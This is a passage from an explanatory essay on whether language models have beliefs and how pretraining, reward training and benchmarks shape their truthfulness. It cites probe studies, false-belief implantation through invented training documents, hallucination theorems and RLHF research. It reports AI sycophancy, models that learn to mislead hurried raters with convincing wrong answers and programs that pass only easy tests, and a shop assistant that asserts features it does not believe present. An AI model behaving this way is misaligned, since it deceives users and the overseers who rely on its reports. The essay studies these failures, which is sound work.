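Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts share prices accurately by predicting the opposite of whatever her uncle, who is always wrong, tells her. Her forecasts depend entirely on him, but they aren't his beliefs, because he invests according to his own forecasts. Similarly, a probe can extract information that the model itself never uses.

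### Truth directions in 2025 and 2026

Later probes did better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction in a model's activations often separated true from false statements on several subjects. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations along such a direction made its answers more truthful, which is evidence that the model uses the direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proved that training on text alone can produce such a direction in a simplified model.

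*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's results with those of a classifier given only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97 per cent accurate on translations from Spanish, compared with 49 per cent for the classifier. This is impressive because the two subjects have little in common. But in a model with 13 billion parameters, probes trained only on "larger than" got nearly every answer on "smaller than" backwards, scoring 7 per cent. In a model with 70 billion parameters, they scored 55 per cent.

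Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer and traced some of these reversals to the early ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, they labelled nearly all the negated sentences the wrong way round, but in the middle layers they classified both kinds well. The early layers seem to record something like whether the names belong together, and the model processes the "not" later. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, though, because their probes failed in the last layers of a different model.

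Arithmetic is harder to probe than geography. Poulis and colleagues could detect the truth of "37 + 15 = 52" only in later layers, and their probes transferred poorly to statements that took several steps to check, such as claims about how many cities on a list are in Germany. Instructing the model to assess correctness also changed the truth direction.

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts were generally better at judging answers to exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that the directions indicating whether a model's own answer was correct were nearly at right angles for different tasks, so a probe for one of these tasks gives almost no information about another.

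Truth directions also depend on what comes before a statement. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put related sentences before the one they were probing. A good probe should respond to some of these, just as someone who reads that a shop has burned down should stop believing that it is open. But the probes often responded to sentences that should have made no difference. When they moved a premise along the truth direction, the conclusion often moved too, so the model apparently uses the direction to draw inferences. Current models have something fairly similar to beliefs about simple facts, but nobody has found one pattern that works for every subject.

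### Giving a model false beliefs on purpose

Researchers can also test for belief by trying to create one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They stated the claim in the prompt, edited particular parameters, or continued training on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether probes classified the claim with true statements.

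Models that read the fact in the prompt used it but often gave it up when challenged. Editing parameters rarely had much effect beyond the edited claim. Training on documents worked best. Models trained this way mostly kept the false belief even when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. Longer reasoning made little difference.

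The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A model trained on this false law used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These detected most of the falsehoods, but none about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five about plausible earlier events. Detection doesn't prove disbelief, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and a probe might respond to traces of those words.

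This is the Sydney example on a larger scale, and a direct counterexample to premise 2. Gradient descent reduced the loss on the documents, and the model ended up with a falsehood that passed most tests for belief. What it had already learned prevented this only for the most implausible claims.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one small model to believe whatever false fact appeared between special markers in its prompt. The share of cases in which it treated a new fact as true, without mentioning where the fact came from, rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 other facts, and to 86 per cent after 10,000. They also translated activations in the middle layers into words and counted those like "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many of these words when it read a false fact, but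 the trained model produced no more for false facts than for true ones. However, the trained model gave up its new beliefs under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

### What a model represents, acts on and says

A model may represent a statement as true, act on it, or assert it, and can do any one of these without the others. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". They scaled probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They measured how far training raised the scores of the character's false beliefs, how often the model defended those beliefs when told that many experts disagreed, and how often it reasoned from them.

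They compared three kinds of training. One used 300 sample answers in the character's voice, and another was a longer procedure designed to instil the character's outlook. The last used narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on many other subjects. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
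|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful material | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The claims in the last row suited a misaligned model rather than Darwin, and its probe score covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities, such as denials that they happened, so comparing the first two rows is fairer. After training on sample answers, the model played its character convincingly, much like an actor playing Darwin, but it hardly changed what it represented as true and usually backed down when challenged.

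The probe scores should be read with some caution. After training on sample answers, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, so they must have scored nearly as high beforehand, perhaps because they sound plausible. A claim's score was also only a weak predictor of whether the model would defend it. In the misaligned models, some claims' scores barely rose even though the models acted on those claims.

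Training directly evaluates only a model's output, through losses or rewards. Gradient descent changes the parameters that produce internal representations, but only in ways that affect the output.

In a toy model, the number *r* is the internal mark for a statement, positive for "true" and negative for "false", and the number *s* determines how the model turns that mark into speech. The model usually affirms the statement if *r* × *s* is positive and denies it if the product is negative. Both numbers start positive, and training rewards denial.

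- If *r* = 2 and *s* = 1, small steps of gradient descent push *s* below zero, while *r* never falls below about 1.7. The model still marks the statement as true but now denies it.
- If *r* = 1 and *s* = 2, *r* falls below zero instead. The model now marks the statement as false and says so.

The two models give the same output after every step, so their losses are always equal. One is like the clerk who stops voicing his opinion, and the other is like the clerk who changes his mind. Training on other tasks may favour one outcome. If the model also needs *r* to answer related questions correctly, changing *r* will raise its loss on those questions, so changing *s* becomes the easier way to reduce the loss on the original task.

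The same problem affects attempts to train a model to believe something. Sutradhar and Roger went on to reward their model for treating the supplied fact as true and never naming the prompt as its source in its answer or written reasoning. The model's measured rate of belief rose further, but they warn that this training makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. Their count of words like "false" in the model's activations is better evidence, because the reward did not depend on it.

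## What training to predict text rewards

In pretraining, true beliefs help a language model only if they improve its predictions of what people write. How much they help depends on how the loss scores probabilities, and on how often and in what ways people write false things.

### Scoring probabilities

Suppose a weather forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent, and her employer fines her $1 for every percentage point she assigned to the outcome that didn't happen. If she says 70 per cent, she can expect to pay 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = $42. If she says 100 per cent, she can expect to pay 0.3 × 100 = $30, so the fines encourage her to exaggerate.

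A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probabilities under which stating one's actual probability gives the best expected score. The logarithmic loss from the Canberra example is proper. If the forecaster thinks the probability of rain is *p* and says it is *q*, her expected loss is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this loss with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest when *q* = *p*. With *p* = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.61 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), and stating 0.9 gives 0.76. The logarithmic loss is also proper for more than two outcomes, because the extra loss from stating the wrong probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

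In pretraining, the outcome to predict is whatever the writer wrote next. By the same calculation, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to the share of texts with the same beginning that continue that way. The best possible model therefore reproduces the true distribution of text. Facts about the world affect the loss only through what people write.

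### When most documents are wrong

Suppose that 70 per cent of the documents that name Australia's capital say it is Sydney, and the other 30 per cent say Canberra. A model could divide its probability between the two answers in various ways:

| Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
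| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |

The model in the last row is almost sure of the right answer, and it has by far the highest average loss. Its loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61, on the 70 per cent of documents that say Sydney. A model equally sure of the wrong answer would have less than half the average loss.

Gradient descent would even remove an existing true opinion. If the toy model from the Canberra example started with a probability of 0.99 for Canberra, training on these documents would lower it to 0.30.

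This is a clear counterexample to premise 2 if the model's probabilities are its beliefs about Australia. But they may only be predictions of what people will say, and someone who knows that Sydney is the wrong answer can still correctly predict that most people will give it. The loss on these documents is the same whether or not the model has also learned which city is the capital.

A model can lower its loss by identifying what kind of document it is reading. Suppose that a quarter of the documents are reference works, and that the answer given is Canberra in 96 per cent of them but in only 8 per cent of the others. The overall share is still 30 per cent. A model that recognises reference works can give Canberra a probability of 0.96 in them and 0.08 elsewhere, reducing its average loss from 0.61 to 0.25. It now has accurate information about Australia, but uses it only when the document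 looks like a reference work. Its answer to a person's question will depend on which kind of document the question resembles.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed in 2021 that this was a practical problem. Their test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of superstitions or misconceptions. The best model they tried answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same kind, as you would expect if larger models were better at predicting common mistakes.

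These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The TruthfulQA questions have also been public for five years, so a current model may do well on them partly because the answers were in its training data.

### How predicting text can separate true from false

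In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed how models could learn to distinguish truth from falsehood without labels. They suggested that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

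They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event happened. The annotators marked about 2.1 per cent of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence for the proposal, because such labels record whether the article presents the event as having happened. In "the minister did not resign", annotators would mark the resignation as false, but the sentence may be true.

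The experiments are more informative. Each training example contained two subjects, each followed by an answer, such as "the capital of France" with "Paris" and "Churchill's nationality" with "British". In a fixed share of the examples both answers were correct, and in the rest the researchers replaced both with random ones.

Suppose that half of the examples are true and there are 512 possible answers. A model that doesn't use the first answer should give the correct second answer a probability of about a half, so its loss is 0.69 nats when the example is true. A model that detects that the first answer is correct can give the correct second answer a probability of nearly 1, which reduces the loss to almost zero. On false examples, its loss is also 0.69 nats lower, because it doesn't reserve half of its probability for an answer that rarely comes. If 99 per cent of the examples are true,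 using the first answer still reduces the loss, but only by about 0.06 nats on average.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small language models with one to three layers on such examples. With 99 per cent true examples and a single layer, training had two phases:

1. Within about 1,000 steps, the model memorised the correct answers. It then predicted the correct second answer almost with certainty, even after a false first one.
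2. After about 7,500 steps, when it had seen about a million examples, its activations began to separate true first answers from false ones. At about the same time, it became less confident of its memorised second answer when the first was false.

The model detects falsehood by comparing the answer it has memorised with the answer it reads. In a simplified version that the researchers analysed mathematically, the two nearly cancel if they agree, which leaves a list of numbers with a smaller overall magnitude. The next operation rescales every list to the same magnitude, so it magnifies what remains after the cancellation, including the prediction of the second answer. The model is therefore more confident in that prediction after a true statement than after a false one.

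The same two phases appeared when the researchers trained slightly larger models on English sentences about real people and places. They also tested an already trained model, Llama-3-8B, on sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was less than a quarter of what it was after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations along the direction that separates true sentences from false ones usually made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

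These experiments show that training to predict text can reward a model for distinguishing true statements from false ones, which helps explain why some probes succeed. They also show that a model can use the distinction to repeat falsehoods more accurately. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several possibilities, and the Llama results don't show that the larger model uses it.

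The "true" answer in these experiments is the one that appears most often in the training data. If most examples had paired Australia with Sydney, the model would have memorised Sydney and treated Canberra as the error. The false answers were also random, so the model could memorise only one answer per subject. But writers who share a misconception all give the same wrong answer, so a model could learn both answers and tell the two groups of writers apart, with nothing to indicate which group was right.

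### Scattered errors and consistent ones

A model trained to predict text can answer a question correctly even if most documents get it wrong, provided their errors are scattered. Suppose 40 per cent of documents give the correct answer and the other 60 per cent are divided equally among six wrong ones. A model that matches the documents gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.1, so if it always outputs its most probable answer, it will always be right. If the mistaken documents all gave the same answer, that answer would have a probability of 0.6 and the model would output it instead.

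This advantage comes from counting and doesn't require any preference for truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether training adds anything more. Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and calculus. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In some training sets each incorrect solution contained a random error, while in others a single false rule produced all the errors for problems of the same type.

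Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. Krestnikov points out that this is misleading if the errors could take many forms. A model that gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each of ten incorrect ones 0.05 wins every comparison, though it only matches the frequencies in its training data. He therefore measured the correct solution's share of the probability given to all the solutions that his error generator could produce:

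P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(incorrect) over every possible error)

Half of the solutions in the training data are correct, so a model that only matches frequencies will produce correct solutions exactly 50 per cent of the time, however many errors are possible. A higher share indicates a preference for the correct solution.

When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 59.0 per cent. Comparing the correct solution only with the incorrect one that appeared in training gave 77.6 per cent, which exaggerates the excess over 50 about threefold. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on this collection, but they also put a lot of probability on solutions that never appeared in training, which could hide a weak preference. On a second collection, models with as few as 12 million parameters showed the preference, and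 the correct solution's share reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million.

With one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8 per cent at 86 million parameters. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which raises their probability, but among solutions of equal length the share was still 49.3 per cent. So the models gave the true and false rules nearly equal weight.

When the consistent errors were more common than the correct solutions, the models usually preferred the false solution. They did so in 72 per cent of comparisons when 60 per cent of the solutions were false, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent were false. Random errors had much less effect. With four of them for every correct solution, the correct solution received a share of 36 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent it would get if the models matched the frequencies.

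Krestnikov then varied how easily a model could predict which wrong answer would appear. In one version, the false solution added a number from a table of ten to the correct product, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which one. For example, if a 3 meant "add 7", the training data would give 12 × 13 as 163 instead of 156. These are the correct solution's shares in larger models, for problems that they had not seen in training:

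| Wrong answers in the training data | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one visible digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share at the two smaller sizes rose to between 47.6 and 49.2 per cent. When the choice depended on a calculation that none of the models learned, the share was between 53 and 56 per cent, similar to the share with random errors.

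The shares below 50 per cent don't show that the models favoured the false answers. Of the probability that the 474-million-parameter model gave to either the correct solution or the wrong one selected by the digit, 65 per cent still went to the correct one. The model's remaining probability went to other wrong answers, so its arithmetic may just have been less reliable. Krestnikov deleted the models, so he can't check which explanation is right. The comparison is also less exact because the random and one-digit versions used different problems.

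Models don't filter out consistent errors, with one exception. When the false rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication and the rest of the solution was correct, the correct solution's share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it's unclear which consistent errors training can filter out.

The first version of the preprint made three stronger claims, which he has withdrawn:

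- **Models prefer the truth more strongly when the false alternative is more complicated.** The idea was that a simple true theory compresses the data better. In the main experiment, replacing one false rule with two raised the rate at which the correct solution won its comparisons from 47 to 79 per cent. But its share of the total probability stayed at 48 per cent, because the two false answers had merely divided their probability between them.
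- **Models prefer consistent false answers to correct ones.** This was an effect of the shorter false solutions.
- **The preference for truth over random errors appears in models of every size.** With the better measure, it doesn't.

The revised evidence is modest, but it supports a plausible account of when predicting text favours the truth. Random errors are hard to predict, so training favours the correct answer over them. A shared misconception is as easy to predict as the truth, and training on text has no general tendency to remove it. In another test, Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and the models again showed no preference for the original text.

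Krestnikov's false rules had few consequences, though, whereas real falsehoods often conflict with other things people write. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will have trouble with reports about where the country's parliament meets. Adding a chain of checks to the mathematical problems did make models more likely to rank the correct solution above a consistent false one, but Krestnikov didn't measure the correct solution's share of the total probability. The experiments therefore don't show how much such conflicts help a model trained on ordinary text. His models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and he makes no claims about those.

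### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on documents that contain no falsehoods can still state falsehoods. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a *hallucination*. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked what "PGGB" stands for, suggested a nonexistent "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau".

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some hallucinations follow from predicting text well. They consider arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that every document is true, contains at most one such fact, and is drawn independently from a fixed source.

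Suppose a model is trained on a million of these documents, and 200,000 of them each contain a fact that appears in no other. If we removed one document at random, there would be a 20 per cent chance that its fact was missing from the rest. A new document should therefore have about a 20 per cent chance of containing a fact that was not in the training documents. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

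A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she says 30 per cent, and likewise for her other forecasts. A calibrated language model has to give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements that are not in its training data, because that is how often they occur. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more possible lunches than real ones, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to falsehoods. When the model generates text of this kind, it will hallucinate about 20 per cent of the time.

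The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the rate of hallucination is at least

(share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of documents. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. For a million documents, the last term is only 0.007. The third is negligible for lunches, but not for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones (ignoring leap years), so the term is about 0.82 and the bound says nothing useful.

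Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger version that covers answers to questions and allows a model to say "I don't know". It replaces the third term with 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, a term that equals 0.0055 for birthdays. If a calibrated model learns from 100 million examples and 20 per cent of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once, its error rate is at least about 18 per cent. They also describe a method that keeps the rate to about 20 per cent, so the bound can't be much higher.

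Their proof compares producing a true statement with recognising one. Any language model can be used as a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If half of the test statements come from the true documents and half are random errors, the model's error rate when producing statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate, apart from small corrections. If true and false birthdays look exactly alike, the classifier is wrong about half the time, and the model is wrong nearly every time it states a birthday it hasn't seen.

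Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because it uses a logarithmic loss. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 10 per cent to a group of statements that make up 20 per cent of the documents. Raising their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, so the loss isn't yet at a minimum. In a test that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reward training. A model that matches text can be calibrated about facts if most documents give the right answers, as they presumably do for exam questions.

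The theorems don't apply to every falsehood. Documents mention Einstein's birthday many times, so no statistical argument implies that a model must get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala say the same about arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule, and about the titles of published articles, even though models have often invented those. Such errors must have other causes. For example, a model that looks only at the previous two words can't tell whether to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". More data wouldn't help, because the correct rule isn't in the model's hypothesis space.

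The theorems also use a very weak notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026), which extends the first theorem, describes a framework in which a fact is whatever the source of documents can state. The proof would apply unchanged if the source were a novelist's notes about invented people. It therefore shows why a good predictor makes up statements that its source would not contain, but not whether the source is accurate.

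### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model could avoid many hallucinations by answering "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes this point against the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Such a model wouldn't be calibrated in the sense of the theorems, because it would give that answer where its training documents state a birthday. But developers don't have to keep a model calibrated to text after pretraining.

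Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from answering "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. An answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and "I don't know" scores 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. A model that guesses can expect nearly three points on 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, and about 250 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. A model that answers "I don't know" every time gets none. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

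"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking one leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper's explanation is that models guess, as students do in exams, because developers select and train them to do well on tests. This is plausible, but the argument shows only that guessing raises test scores, not how much of the guessing comes from the tests and how much was already there after pretraining.

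The blog Live in the Future reports figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis that show why the choice of score matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, correctly answered 57 per cent of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, the highest score any model had reached on it. But it gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, a figure called its "hallucination rate". It therefore got about 37 per cent of all the questions wrong, and it declined to answer or only partly answered the other 6 per cent.

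Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty in advance. If it should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75 per cent, this is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper's own list of examples gives a penalty of 2, but that corresponds to a threshold of about 67 per cent.) The expected score for answering is then

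*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60 per cent sure can expect to lose 0.6.

Such a penalty can reverse a ranking. With 57 correct answers and 37 wrong ones out of 100, GPT-5.5 would score 57 − 111 = −54. A more cautious model with 45 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 50 admissions of ignorance would score 45 − 15 = 30, although it would rank lower on correct answers alone. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.5, because its instructions didn't mention the penalty, and it might have declined more questions if they had. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. They also want the most influential tests to adopt the scheme, since a separate test for hallucinations would have little effect if all the others still rewarded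 guessing.

A model's confidence also limits how well it can respond to a penalty. In the example where 70 per cent of documents say Sydney, a model whose confidence matches the documents is 70 per cent sure of the wrong answer. It should decline to answer if the penalty is 3, but say Sydney if the penalty is 1, where the threshold is 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of the documents said Sydney, it should say Sydney under either penalty.

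## Training on approval and on checked answers

After pretraining, developers train a language model on scores for whole answers. A false answer can now lower the model's score even if it is what most people would have written, provided that the rater or automatic checker behind the score can detect that it is false.

### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI used people's preferences to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The usual procedure has four steps:

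1. People write sample answers, and the pretrained model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and raters say which they prefer.
3. Developers train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a number, so that preferred answers get higher numbers than rejected ones.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

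In step 3, the reward model's scores for two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), serve as a prediction of what a rater will choose:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice, as in the Canberra example. If both scores start at 0, each choice has a predicted probability of 0.5. Suppose a rater chooses A and, for simplicity, gradient descent adjusts the scores directly. One step of size 1 raises A's score to 0.5 and lowers B's to −0.5, which raises the predicted probability of A to 0.73.

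Suppose a user writes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which is false. Answer A fluently agrees and answer B corrects the user. A quarter of the raters know the facts and always choose B. The others find A more convincing and choose it 80 per cent of the time, so A wins 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model's loss is lowest when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

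Step 4 then exaggerates this majority. A model trained to predict text in which 60 per cent of answers agreed with the user would agree 60 per cent of the time, but one trained for the highest expected reward should agree every time. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the model does best by multiplying its original odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this is about 58, so a model that used to agree with the user 20 per cent of the time would then agree 94 per cent of the time.

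The truth of an answer affects this result only through the raters who recognise it. If half of them had known the facts, A would have won only 40 per cent of the comparisons, and the same training would have made the model correct the user nearly every time. Some developers use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the raters' choices matter in the same way.

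### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

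Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters encouraged this by analysing 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

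They then tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that also explained the user's mistake usually beat the false answer. But on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, where it most needed correcting, the false answer still beat the explained correction 45 per cent of the time.

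The effect on the finished assistant was less clear. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reward training, but they were already present when that training began, so raters can't be the only cause.

Newer evidence suggests that raters are less biased than they seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. When the user is right, a preference for agreement favors true answers. But the average is weak evidence of how raters treat misconceptions, and because training exaggerates majority preferences, even a small preference for agreeing with misconceptions could have a large effect.

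### Wrong answers that raters accept

Raters may want the truth and still fail to recognise it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters have little time. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on approval.) The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the answers were correct, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

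For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Human judges typically tried a program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

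| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and defended them more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests. The one written after training passed only 26.8 per cent, but it fooled the judge.

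This experiment is good evidence because people made the final judgements and the researchers knew the right answers. It used small models and hurried raters, so the figures may not apply to a company that pays experts to check each answer carefully. But giving raters more time only helps with mistakes they can find.

### Confused or uncommitted?

A model may state a falsehood because it has a false belief or because such statements earn good ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *Machine Bullshit*. They took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard to their truth.

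In their main experiment, the model was an online shop's assistant. It could see a table of three products' features, but the customer could see only the prices and asked which products had a certain feature. The researchers changed the table's entry for the cheapest product so that it listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or didn't mention it. They ran 1,200 scenarios in all three versions. A second language model read each reply and recorded what the assistant had claimed.

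The assistants were versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b from before and after reward training for customer satisfaction. Although *Machine Bullshit* describes this as training on human feedback, no people rated the answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the earlier paper that produced the models, explain that Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and chose between pairs of conversations. These are the results for Llama-3-8b, before and after training:

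| Feature in the assistant's table | Claims it is present | Claims it is unknown | Claims it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Liang and colleagues summarised the change with *Cramér's V*, a measure of association that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when either completely determines the other. The association between the table and the assistant's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

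If the three versions are equally common, the assistant's claim to a customer that the cheapest product has the feature is right 73 per cent of the time before training and 39 per cent afterwards. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. In Nozick's terms, training improved the assistant's adherence, because it now almost always reported the feature when it was there. But training also removed most of the sensitivity of its claims, because it usually reported the feature even when it wasn't there.

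Liang and colleagues conclude that the model does not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it". Cramér's V can't support this conclusion by itself, since a model that misread the table would also make claims that didn't match it. The researchers therefore asked the model separately whether it believed that the product had the feature. The only permitted answers were "1" for yes and "2" for no, and they took the probability of the first piece of the model's answer as its degree of belief. They then calculated a *Bullshit Index*:

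1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

An honest model scores near 0 on the index, and so does a consistent liar, because its claims also depend on its beliefs. After reward training, the index rose by about 0.29, and the model asserted features more often even when its measured belief in them was low.

There are three problems with this evidence:

- **The belief question has no "unknown" option.** False claims increased most when the table didn't mention the feature. In that case neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer, so the measure is least informative where the change was greatest.
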